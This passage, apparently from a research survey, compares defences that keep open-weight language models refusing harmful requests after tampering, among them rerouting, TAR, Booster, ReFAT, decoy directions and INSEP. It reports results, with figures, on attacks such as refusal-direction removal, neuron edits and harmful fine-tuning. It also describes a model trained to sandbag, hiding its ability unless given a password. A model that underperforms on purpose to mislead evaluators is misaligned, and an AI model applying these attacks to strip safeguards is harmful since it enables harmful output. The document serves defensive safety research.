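They suggest that the HarmBench classifier often judges an answer by its first words, even if the rest is incoherent. Schwinn and Geisler used the same classifier, but they checked 20 random outputs by hand and found only one false positive, so incoherent answers misjudged as harmful probably don't explain their 100 percent attack success rate. The two attacks also differed in strength, and most likely rerouting makes many answers incoherent under a moderately strong embedding attack but fails under a stronger one.

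### A hidden capability

Rerouting did better against a more restricted kind of intervention in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, August 2026). The paper studies sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer multiple-choice science questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password. They then tried to get correct answers without the password by choosing one direction at each of a few layers and replacing the activations' component along it with its usual value in the unlocked model. This amounts to directional ablation followed by adding a fixed vector.

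They measured how much of the hidden ability came back:

recovery = (accuracy after intervention − locked accuracy) / (unlocked accuracy − locked accuracy)

With the password lock alone, recovery was 99 percent. With rerouting added, it was −11 percent, so the recovery intervention left the model slightly worse than before. Setting the component to zero also failed, and more flexible linear maps recovered at most 2 percent.

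Rerouting did not remove the ability. With the password, the rerouted model's accuracy was still within four percentage points of the original. When Le and colleagues removed the rerouting adapter, they restored the plain lock, which the same intervention opens almost completely.

One of the linear maps reproduced the unlocked activations closely, with an error of 0.14 overall and 0.01 along the direction that controlled the lock, but it recovered nothing. Le and colleagues say this is because the adapters act every time the model runs, so later layers disrupt the activations again after the intervention corrects them. If so, rerouting would have an advantage over a defence that moves a signal to a new fixed position. Alternatively, the remaining error may have contained something the model needed. The researchers claim only that rerouting defeated the fixed interventions they tried, and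 they note that embedding attacks tailored to each input can break it.

The −11 percent also may not generalise far. It comes from one small model, and on another rerouted model, released by other researchers, the same method recovered 35 percent of the hidden ability, counting only coherent output. Rerouting therefore still kept much of the ability hidden, but not all of it. When incoherent output was counted too, recovery appeared to be 89 percent, because the model could pick the right answer but often wrote incoherent text.

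The fine-tuning result is also odd. Le and colleagues report that fine-tuning recovered at most 19 percent of the ability in their own rerouted model, yet other researchers have undone rerouting this way with little effort. Che and colleagues used rerouting to suppress hazardous biological knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and of the eight methods they compared, it best balanced suppression with preserved ability. It cut accuracy on the hazardous questions from 70 to 26 percent, about the level of guessing. The strongest of six tampering attacks brought accuracy back to 66 percent, and even the longest fine-tuning attacks they tested were brief. Le and colleagues' fine-tuning may have been too weak to show how much of the ability an attacker could recover.

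### Hiding compared with never learning

O'Brien and colleagues compared rerouting with filtering the training data. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data filtered to remove text about dual-use biology, and applied rerouting to a model trained on the unfiltered data. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles quickly undid the rerouting but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. The filtered models also held up well through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text.

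Adding rerouting did help in one way, by largely preventing the filtered models from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt. No combination of filtering and rerouting withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and such information.

These experiments tested knowledge, not refusals, but they agree with the adapter result. Rerouting makes an ability harder to reach without removing it. The method can protect open weights only if no unprotected version is available, and anyone can download the original Llama-3, which has no rerouting.

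### Which small changes remain untested?

The steering attack in the original paper is the clearest test of a low-rank change against a rerouted model's refusals, but it used only one strength. Le and colleagues tested low-rank changes more thoroughly, but on hidden answers to science questions rather than on refusals. Che and colleagues tested nine Llama models, including the released rerouted one, with limited perturbations to activations, removal of the least important 15 percent of weights, and fine-tuning. All the safety-trained models were vulnerable to some form of tampering, especially fine-tuning.

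None of these studies limited an attack to a few coordinates or MLP neurons, or applied directional ablation of refusal to a rerouted model. *Bait-and-Recover* (2026), which proposes a defence against weight edits that remove refusal, also reports no direct comparison with circuit breakers.

Rerouting is most likely to work against a sparse change that only suppresses refusal, because the harmful answer would still have to pass through the rerouted layers. A sparse change that stops the rerouting itself is a more serious concern. The adapters must respond to some difference between harmful and ordinary text to treat them differently, and, as with refusal training, the loss does not favour many independent signals over one. Rerouting could therefore depend on its own small set of coordinates or neurons. Repeating the coordinate and neuron experiments on rerouted models would test this.

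## Does tamper-resistant training protect refusals?

Rerouting makes harmful answers harder to produce, but brief fine-tuning can undo it. One likely reason is that its training doesn't simulate later changes to the weights. Tamper-resistant training simulates such changes by repeatedly fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful answers, and adjusts the original each time so that the same attack would be less effective. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced a prominent method of this kind, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance).

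### Rehearsing the attack

TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, such as training to refuse. Each update has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the developer copies the weights and fine-tunes the copy on harmful answers for 64 steps, as an attacker would. In the outer loop, the developer measures how strongly the attacked copy still favours refusals, and moves the original weights in the direction that should improve this measure. The developer then discards the copy and begins the next update with a new attack.

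If θ stands for the original weights and attack(θ) for the weights after the inner loop, the quantity to minimise is

λ_TR × (average of L_TR(attack(θ)) over sampled attacks) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

For refusals, L_TR is a preference loss, which is low when the attacked model favours a refusal over a harmful answer to the same request. The second term protects the model's ability on ordinary text x:

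L_retain(θ) = L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

L_LM is the usual next-token prediction loss, h(x) is the residual stream of the model being trained, and h₀(x) is that of the model TAR started from. Like the retain loss in rerouting, this term penalises drift in activations on ordinary text. The two λ values set the weight of each goal.

TAR computes the gradient of L_TR at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the original ones, as if the attack added a fixed amount to the weights. An exact update would also account for how a small change to the original weights alters the result of the attack's 64 training steps. This would require differentiating through every step, which takes too much computation for a model with billions of weights.

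This shortcut ignores how much of the defender's change the attacker's training erases. Suppose a model has one weight, w, the attacker's loss is cw²/2, and the learning rate is η, so that each step multiplies w by 1 − ηc. After 64 steps, 53 percent of any change the defender makes to w survives if ηc is 0.01, but only 4 percent survives if ηc is 0.05. The shortcut treats both changes as if they survived in full, so TAR may devote training to changes that the attacker would mostly erase.

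### Better at hiding knowledge than at keeping refusals

TAR protected refusals only modestly. Tamirisa and colleagues ran five fine-tuning attacks on three versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then measured attack success rates on HarmBench. The rate averaged 72.5 percent for the original model, 84.8 percent for a rerouted version and 63.9 percent for the TAR version (the paper's text gives 61.7). TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10, a large drop for a reduction of about nine points in attack success.

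The method did much better at suppressing knowledge. Across 26 fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model averaged 35 percent on questions about hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25 percent. The undefended model scored 70.5 percent, and models trained with four other suppression methods scored between 61 and 66 percent. For this task the researchers used a different L_TR, which pushes the attacked copy towards complete uncertainty about the next token. They had earlier tried raising the attacker's loss, but the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then fell again. The method again reduced the model's general ability, and accuracy on other subjects fell from 67 to 55 percent.

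TAR resisted an attack better when its training had included a similar one. An attack that trained the model on ordinary text and then on biology text brought accuracy on the hazardous questions back to 58.7 percent when TAR's training had not included this sequence, but to only 29.7 percent when it had. Protection was consistent for about 500 steps of an attack, but by 1,000 steps it varied with the order of the attacker's data. Outside researchers discovered this variation, and Tamirisa and colleagues then found that a software fault had made their test attacks reuse data orders from training.

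### Booster and RepNoise

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, rehearse a single step of the attack instead of 64. They minimise

f(w) + λ [h(w) − h(w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)]

where w is the weights, f is the loss on refusals and h is the loss on harmful answers. The bracket is the amount by which one step of length α along the harmful gradient would lower h. Shrinking it makes the model learn more slowly from harmful examples. Booster also skips the second derivatives, so each update needs only three gradient calculations. Its intended users are companies that fine-tune models on customers' data, where a few harmful examples may hide among many harmless ones.

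RepNoise, an earlier method, pushes the model's internal states for harmful text towards random noise. Huang and colleagues object that fine-tuning can sometimes reshape those states again. In tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, a RepNoise version of Llama-2-7B had an average attack success rate of 74.5 percent after fine-tuning, so any protection from the noise did not last.

### Forty tries per attack

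A defence can look strong because its designers tested it against attacks with badly chosen settings. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to reduce this problem. They tested 21 open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had released. They used nine attacks, of which six fine-tuned the model on harmful data, two fine-tuned it on harmless data, and one altered the input embeddings.

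For each model and fine-tuning attack, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings. The researchers kept the most harmful result that stayed within their 10 percent limit on lost ability, which they measured with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which gives higher scores to answers that are specific and convincing. Under one attack, the limit ruled out the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B, which had dropped from 59 to 18 percent on MMLU-Pro.

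Every model exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack. Size offered no protection in a smaller set of trials, where Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93. TAR had the clearest effect of the five released defences:

| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, undefended | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Worst harmfulness score after an attack | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Average share of requests refused after malicious attacks | 10% | 38% |
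| MMLU-Pro score before any attack | about 0.45 | about 0.18 |

The drop in ability in the last row makes the first row hard to interpret, since a weaker model also writes less useful harmful answers. Part of that drop is a formatting problem. The TAR model often left out the letter of its chosen option, and a more forgiving grader raised its score to 0.24, still far below the undefended model's. But the second row shows that TAR preserved some refusals. TAR also looked better under a second StrongREJECT scorer, averaging 0.41 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model.

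Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defences themselves, using the settings from the original papers. TAR lowered the average score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect in two other models. With Booster, the score stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score in both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

Tuning the defences helped only when the attack was weak. In one test, the attacker had at most 64 training steps and only 2 percent of the data was harmful. With tuned settings, Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 in Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 in Llama-3-8B. A simplified TAR, with a single step in its inner loop, cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength attack, scores stayed at 0.82 or higher whatever the settings. Protection against weak attacks is useful in the situation Booster was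 designed for, where a company controls how long it trains a model on a customer's data, but it does little for open-weight models, because the attacker chooses how long to train them.

### Should resistance to fine-tuning carry over to activations?

TAR, Booster and RepNoise are all intended as defenses against fine-tuning, which changes weights. In one sense, this differs little from changing activations, because abliteration also removes the refusal direction by changing weights. A model that resisted every possible weight change would therefore resist abliteration.

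But TAR trains only against weight changes that gradient descent on harmful examples reaches in a few dozen steps. Suppose the loss on harmful answers is 7 everywhere within a distance of 1 from the current weights, and falls to 1 at a distance of 3 along one particular line. Fine-tuning in small steps makes no progress on the flat part because there is no slope to follow, and Booster's penalty is zero for any α up to 1. An edit calculated from average activations doesn't need a slope, so it could land directly at the low point. In one 1,000-step attack on a TAR model trained to suppress biology, the attacker's loss leveled off in this way and never fell below 7. A failed fine-tuning attack like this can't show whether there is a low point nearby.

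There is also reason to expect TAR to give some protection against activation perturbations. In the small OLMo model that Labunets studied, training steps towards compliant answers pushed activations against the refusal direction. If harmful fine-tuning works partly by weakening that direction, TAR's simulated attacks weaken it during training, and the outer loop may strengthen other signals to compensate.

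The evidence suggests that some of TAR's resistance to fine-tuning carries over to activation perturbations, but that very little does for some other methods. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that removing the refusal direction undid most refusals in a Llama model trained with SEAM, a method that makes harmful fine-tuning wreck the model's general ability. This is unsurprising, because removing a direction involves no fine-tuning and so never triggers the damage. TAR models kept more of their refusals, but it is unclear how many, because the paper gives two very different figures for the same test set. It also counts a refusal as broken if any one of many attempts succeeded, which favours the attacker. The TAR model had lost about 20 points on a knowledge test, so some of its apparent resistance may again come from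 reduced ability.

Kuo and colleagues also tested the reverse and found that training a model to withstand the loss of its refusal direction made it no more resistant to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can adjust every weight and create a new way to produce harmful answers, so a model that withstands one fixed edit may still be vulnerable to it.

Booster's results are mixed. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, tested it on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, mostly against forms of direction removal. They scored each model by multiplying how harmless it stays under attack, the quality of its answers, and the share of its knowledge that it keeps, so a perfect model scores 1. Models with Booster averaged 0.474, undefended models 0.469, and models with rerouting 0.563. Booster improved five models and made three worse, including Mistral-7B, which fell from 0.25 to 0.04. In Qwen2.5-7B,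 it reduced harmfulness after plain direction removal from 0.80 to 0.43, but only from 0.85 to 0.77 when the attacker searched for the best settings. Brugere and colleagues used Booster's published settings throughout, and tuning might have prevented some of the damage.

TamperBench provides little evidence on this question. Its one attack on internal representations raised harmfulness comparatively little in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. But each run took seven to eight times the resources of a fine-tuning run, so Hossain and colleagues used a single group of settings instead of searching for the best one. The attack also changed input embeddings, with no limit on how many coordinates it altered. None of these studies tested how many coordinates or MLP neurons must change before a tamper-resistant model stops refusing.

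### Leaving the knowledge out

Every defence so far leaves the model able to do harmful things and tries to protect whatever stops it from doing them. The data filtering that O'Brien and colleagues compared with rerouting instead limits how much dangerous knowledge the model learns. Their filter first finds documents containing at least two terms from a list of keywords about dual-use biology. The strictest version deletes all of these, about 8 percent of the documents in the main training set. A milder version uses a small classifier to make the final decision for part of the data. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of unrelated abilities.

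O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models by searching for changes to the prompt's activations, at several layers, that would improve answers to hazardous questions in general. The changes helped little when the model judged each possible answer separately, but were surprisingly effective when it saw all the options together. The researchers suspect that the changes led the model to guess using a shortcut. Always choosing the longest option scores 46 percent on the original version of the test. The researchers had removed the most guessable questions, but other clues may have remained. Adding rerouting to the filtered models weakened these attacks.

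Switching off a refusal can't give a model knowledge it never had, because it only changes which of the available answers the model gives. The person making the change would have to supply the missing facts, and a small change can carry little information. In Fort's small models, an attacker had to control 15 to 24 coordinates for each token they dictated. At that rate, overwriting a whole vector of 4,096 coordinates could dictate roughly 170 to 270 tokens, and overwriting ten would not be enough for one. The attacker would also need to know the text already. Fine-tuning can add much more information, but even 300 million tokens of relevant text did not bring the filtered models up to the level of the unfiltered one.

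A prompt can also supply the missing facts. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant scientific abstract before each question, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. They also tried to strengthen the filter by adding documents with deliberately false biology, but this did not clearly help and often raised scores on the hazardous questions. They left TAR out of their comparison because training it is delicate and takes a lot of compute, so the resistance of TAR and filtering has not been compared directly under the same attacks.

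Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't repair an existing model, and it only helps with harms that depend on specialised knowledge. A model doesn't need rare facts to write a threatening message, so developers still depend on refusals for requests like that.

Training data can also affect how well refusals survive abliteration. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) compared models that had learned to refuse from different kinds of early training text, testing each on 50 harmful prompts. Models whose data combined several safety signals, such as rewritten harmful passages and special tags, kept most of their refusals after abliteration, while models that had learned a narrow style of refusal lost many more. Fifty prompts are too few to interpret small differences between models, but the overall pattern agrees with Labunets's finding that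 more varied refusals are harder to remove with a single direction.

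## Can refusal be trained to survive the loss of a direction or of neurons?

Data filtering limits what a model knows, and tamper-resistant training mainly defends against fine-tuning. Neither is designed to stop someone from deleting the refusal direction or switching off the neurons that carry refusal. Newer safety training has not reliably solved this problem either. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer open models. After direction-based removal, the newer model kept between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more refusal than the older one, depending on the pair and the method.

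Several groups have therefore built defences against the removal of directions or neurons. Some train the model to refuse while its activations are perturbed, some spread refusal over more of the model, and others make the refusal direction hard to find.

### Training while the signal is disturbed

Latent adversarial training applies the standard remedy for adversarial examples to activations. At each step, a search looks for the perturbation that most weakens refusal, and the developer then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite it. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, write the goal as

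max over θ of the average over harmful requests of [ min over δ in T of z(H + δ) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, H is its activations for a request, δ is the perturbation and T is the set of allowed perturbations. The score z is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a refusal to that of a compliant answer. Suppose these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.01, so z is log 90, or 4.5. If the worst perturbation in T changes them to 0.2 and 0.4, z drops to −0.7. Training adjusts θ to raise this lower value.

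T might contain every vector up to a certain length, in which case training covers a sparse change only if it is short enough. A limit of 6 would exclude a change of 4 to each of nine coordinates, which has length 12, but would allow a change of 0.09 to all 4,096 coordinates. A developer could instead define T by the number of changed coordinates, but the inner search would have to choose among an enormous number of coordinate sets at every training step.

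Even the ordinary search takes a lot of computation. Yu and colleagues' method, ReFAT (refusal feature adversarial training), removes the refusal direction instead of searching. For each batch of training examples, they recompute the direction from random samples of harmful and harmless requests. They then set the component of each harmful request's activations along that direction to the average for harmless requests, and train the model to refuse anyway. They use the average because setting the component to zero noticeably damaged the models in early trials.

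They chose this substitute after studying four kinds of prompt attack on three models. Successful attacks shifted the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction, and restoring the lost component stopped most of them. A model that can refuse without this component should therefore also resist such prompts.

But a model that resists prompt attacks may still be unable to refuse without the component. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) trained five reasoning models to have the same activations for a disguised harmful request as for the plain version. Prompt attackers trained against the defended models had almost no success on three of them. Yet subtracting a single direction from a defended model's activations made it comply with harmful requests again.

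According to Young, ReFAT cut the success rate of attacks that remove the refusal direction from 53 to 10 percent in Llama-3-8B. A related method, DeepRefusal, removes the direction at random during fine-tuning so that the model learns to rebuild its refusal. It reportedly cut attack success by about 95 percent. Kuo and colleagues' abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) adds simulated removal to existing defences. They found that it lowered the success of removal attacks, and of attacks that supply the start of a compliant answer, by 10 to 20 percent.

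LAPT (layer-wise adversarial patch training), from Gu and colleagues, uses random perturbations instead of harmful ones. They add long random vectors at the layers where refusals break most easily and train the model for 20 steps to give its original safe answers. They then blend the new weights with the old ones to limit the loss of ability. On held-out cases from their own benchmark, the average attack success at the worst layer and its neighbours fell from 29 to 9 percent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 35 to 28 percent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

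These results do not show whether LAPT helps against sparse changes or the removal of a direction, because the test used the same kind of dense random vectors as the training. A random vector has almost no component along the refusal direction, so LAPT may train a model to refuse when the refusal signal is diluted without training it to refuse when the signal is missing.

### Spreading refusal over more of the model

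Labunets's experiments suggest that stock openings help concentrate refusal in one direction. Extended-refusal fine-tuning trains models on longer refusals, which spread the refusal signal over many tokens. Young reports that removing the refusal direction lowered refusal by at most 10 percent in models trained this way, compared with 70 to 80 percent in the original models. According to the survey by Brugere and colleagues, the method's developers tested it only against direction removal, on three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, and did not compare it with other defences.

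Other methods spread refusal over more neurons. During training, *NeuronGuard* (2026) suppresses the neurons that dominate refusal, and regularly reselects them because a fixed list soon becomes outdated. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) combines similar targeted suppression with randomly switching off neurons, and reports much better resistance to attacks on neurons.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, tested a method of this kind against the loss of both neurons and a direction. They rank the neurons that seem to matter most for safety and freeze their weights. They start fine-tuning with the top-ranked neurons switched off, then switch off more at regular intervals until the model has to refuse without any of them. At the end, they switch all the neurons back on, which leaves the model with its old refusal mechanism plus whatever it learned to use instead.

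They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT. Each cell shows the score after an attack on the original model, then on the retrained one:

| Model | Neurons removed, chosen as in training | Neurons removed by NeuroStrike | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 |
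| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 |

In the first column, the attacker chose neurons again using the retrained model, and scores are based on the most harmful of five answers to each request. When the attacker could remove 15 percent of the neurons, three times the usual limit, scores rose only to between 0.25 and 0.39.

On Gemma, fine-tuning lowered the first score more when the selected neurons were pruned. The score fell from 0.71 to 0.52 without pruning, to 0.50 with random neurons pruned, to 0.38 with all the selected neurons pruned at the start, and to 0.23 with them pruned gradually. The models lost little ability, with MMLU scores falling by at most about three points. The retrained models wrongly refused only 1 to 4 of 100 harmless questions that sound harmful, although the training data included other questions from the same test set.

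The last column of the table is encouraging because the training never removed a direction. One possible explanation is that the newly recruited neurons write refusal into the residual stream along other directions, but Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not measure this. Their attacks on the models' internals only deleted signals, whereas Kazemi and colleagues broke refusals by pushing one neuron far outside its normal range. Having many backup neurons may not help if one very large signal can outweigh them all.

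Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also retested two older defences on Llama-3-8B. DeepRefusal kept harmfulness scores low, at 0.25, 0.06 and 0.07 under the three attacks, but it wrongly refused 48 of the 100 harmless questions. Rerouting scored 0.16 under the first attack and 0.24 after removal of the direction, but 0.79 under NeuroStrike, almost as high as the undefended model's 0.84. A rerouted model can therefore still depend on a limited set of neurons, and a test that targets the wrong neurons would miss this.

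### Hiding the refusal direction

An attacker who removes a direction first has to estimate it, usually by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, disrupts this step with a method called AMRA. Truong edits the matrices that write to the residual stream so that they replace the refusal direction r with a random vector a, the alias:

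o′ = o + (o · r)(a − r)

Here o is a block's original output and r has length 1. If o is (5, 2), r is (1, 0) and a is (0.1, −0.3), the new output is (0.5, 0.5). Truong then adjusts the matrices that read from the stream so that later layers respond to the alias roughly as they did to the original signal. Like rerouting, AMRA can protect open weights only if the unprotected version was never released.

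AMRA's own results are hard to interpret. They use a refusal score, where higher means more refusal. After the direction was removed, the undefended Gemma-2-9B scored −16.0 and the AMRA version −1.3, but AMRA also cut the model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 56 to 34 percent. For Llama-3-8B, the undefended model scored 5.7 and the AMRA version 7.8, with little loss of ability. The 5.7 suggests that the attack had not worked well even without AMRA.

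*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) adds a false signal instead of disguising the real refusal signal. It repurposes a few MLP neurons that normally contribute little. When a request looks harmful, these neurons write a large vector perpendicular to the refusal direction. The vector's size grows roughly with the square of the refusal signal, so harmless requests are affected much less.

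Suppose the decoy shifts harmful requests by 30 along one axis at an early layer, and later layers add a refusal signal of 3 along a perpendicular axis. The difference in means at the later layers is then (30, 3), which is almost entirely decoy. If the attacker removes this direction at every layer, the decoy disappears early on, but the later layers still add their signal of (0, 3), and the removal takes away only about 1 percent of it. If the attacker then estimates the direction again with the first removal still in place, the new estimate points almost exactly along the refusal signal.

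Muhamed and colleagues tested decoys and several released defences on Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Defence | Attack success, one removal | Attack success, best of 200 automated edits | Attack success, repeated re-estimation | Harmless but alarming-sounding questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 89% | – | 95% |
| Latent adversarial training | 7% | 82% | – | 21% |
| ReFAT | 4% | 85% | 60% | 60% |
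| Rerouting | 1% | 24% | 75% | 96% |
| Decoys | 2% | 18% | 65% | 92% |

The fourth column shows the highest success rate over eight rounds. In that test, Muhamed and colleagues used a version with more varied decoys, which makes repeated removal harder but protects less well against a single removal.

All the defences in the table did well when the attacker removed one direction once. ReFAT and latent adversarial training then failed almost completely against the automated search, and the other two lost most of their protection under repeated re-estimation. ReFAT's 60 percent may make it look more robust than it is, since its conversation score had already fallen to 2.5 out of 10 after the first round. Decoys still have the practical advantage of needing little compute, about two minutes on a single GPU per run. They kept the success rate of a single removal below 10 percent in all six model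 families tested.

### Making harmful and harmless requests overlap

INSEP, the method from Brugere and colleagues, weakens the contrast that the attacker measures. For each request, let p be the component of its activation along the refusal direction. The separability of the two groups at a given layer is

d = (average p for harmful requests − average p for harmless requests)² / (variance of p for harmful requests + variance of p for harmless requests)

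In the original Llama-3.2-1B, the two averages were 2.13 apart and the standard deviation within the groups was 0.39, so the ratio was 2.13² / (2 × 0.39²), or about 15. After training, the averages were only 0.09 apart and the standard deviation was 1.33, so the ratio was about 0.002. Shrinking all the activations would not lower the ratio, because halving them divides both the numerator and the denominator by four.

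A model could also reach a low ratio by losing its ability to recognise harm. Other terms in the loss therefore train it to keep its original refusals and answers to harmless requests, and to refuse even after a compliant opening. Each training step focuses on the requests that are still easiest to tell apart and recomputes the refusal direction from them.

After training, a different direction still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but removing it did little damage, giving a harm score of 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the undefended model, removing the equivalent direction gave a score of 0.40, compared with 0.54 for the ordinary refusal direction.

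### Comparing seven defences

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six published defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each defence three times per model and used five attacks:

- removing the difference in means
- removing it with a correction for its normal value
- removing several directions found among harmful activations
- searching automatically for the best edit
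- supplying a compliant opening for the answer

The score combines safety with usefulness:

score = (1 − harm) × (the lowest of coherence, directness and 1 − wrong refusals) × (share of MMLU accuracy kept, at most 1)

Coherence is the share of responses that are well-formed text, directness is the share that answer the question asked, and wrong refusals are refusals of harmless requests. On Qwen2.5-7B, INSEP's average harm was 0.075, its lowest quality measure was 0.936 and it lost no knowledge, so its score was (1 − 0.075) × 0.936 × 1, or 0.87.

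| Defence | Mean score, average over attacks | Mean score, strongest attack only | Average harm | Lowest quality measure on any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0.083 | 0.783 |
| Rerouting | 0.563 | 0.323 | 0.308 | 0.621 |
| ART | 0.556 | 0.403 | 0.352 | 0.671 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.517 | 0.215 | 0.225 | 0.132 |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.225 | 0.377 | 0.103 |
| None | 0.469 | 0.170 | 0.499 | 0.897 |
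| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.230 | 0.586 | 0.928 |
| AMRA (seven models) | 0.378 | 0.326 | 0.162 | 0.170 |

INSEP had the highest average score on every model. When only the strongest attack counted, it came first on every model except Mistral-7B, where rerouting scored slightly higher. Each of the other defences did worse than no defence on at least one model.

A low harm score can be misleading, as the last two columns show, because a harm classifier counts gibberish, evasion and blanket refusal as safe. A defence that breaks the model can therefore get a lower harm score than one that works. Latent adversarial training reduced the harm score to 0.003 on Llama-3.2-1B, but the model then refused 86 percent of the harmless test requests and had an overall score of 0.087. AMRA reached a harm score of 0.007 on Gemma-2-2B, but only 17 percent of the model's responses answered the question.

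In this comparison, average harm was higher with ReFAT than with no defence, which seems to contradict ReFAT's reported cut in attack success from 53 to 10 percent. The results may differ partly because Llama-3-8B was not among the eight models, and because Brugere and colleagues trained ReFAT on new models with its published settings. The range of attacks also matters, because on Qwen2.5-7B ReFAT raised the harm from supplied openings from 0.10 to 0.53, which a test of direction removal would miss. In tests by Muhamed and colleagues, the released ReFAT model resisted a single removal but not the automated search. ReFAT's original result is therefore probably sound, but only for a narrow attack on a particular model.

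The comparison also favours INSEP in some ways. Brugere and colleagues were testing their own method, and they chose its training data partly by comparing results on Llama-3.2-1B, one of the eight test models. They used published settings for the other defences, but when they tried 100 combinations of settings, the best rerouted version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.76, up from 0.46. That is still below INSEP's 0.87, but the gap is much smaller than in the table.

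Overlap along the refusal direction explains only part of INSEP's success. The Qwen model still scored 0.69 when trained without the separability term and on randomly chosen requests, compared with 0.88 for full INSEP in the same experiment and 0.47 with no defence. The rest of the training therefore produced more than half of the improvement.

Brugere and colleagues let attackers estimate directions on the defended models, but did not test attackers who use optimisation to find a new direction there. This is a serious omission, because Wollschläger and colleagues used optimisation to find working directions that averaging misses. Just letting attackers also choose among several token positions raised the worst-case harm for Llama-3.2-1B defended with INSEP to 0.33, although a version trained on five positions kept it to 0.13. INSEP gave almost no protection against fine-tuning. After 100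 steps on harmful data, the defended Llama model had a harm score of 0.72, compared with 0.73 for the undefended one.

### Which defences have faced a sparse change?

Most tests of these defences removed directions, and only a few changed neurons:

| Defence | Tested against removal of directions | Tested against changes to neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Latent adversarial training | Yes, in later studies | No |
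| ReFAT | Yes | No |
| DeepRefusal | Yes | Yes, in a later study |
| LAPT | No, mainly random dense vectors | No |
| Extended refusals | Yes | No |
| Gradual pruning and retraining | Yes | Yes, up to 15 percent of neurons |
| AMRA | Yes | No |
| Decoys | Yes | Only attempts to disable the decoys |
| INSEP | Yes | No |

None of these tests limited how many residual-stream coordinates an attacker could change. The tests on neurons removed large groups, rather than the 50 neurons that Liu, Li and Wu studied or the single neuron that Kazemi and colleagues changed.

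If a model still refuses after a direction is removed, that is only weak evidence that its refusal would survive changes to a few neurons. INSEP, for example, makes harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction, but a simple classifier can still use the activations to tell them apart. Individual neurons in a model trained with INSEP could therefore still respond to harmful requests, and some of them could still control whether the model refuses.
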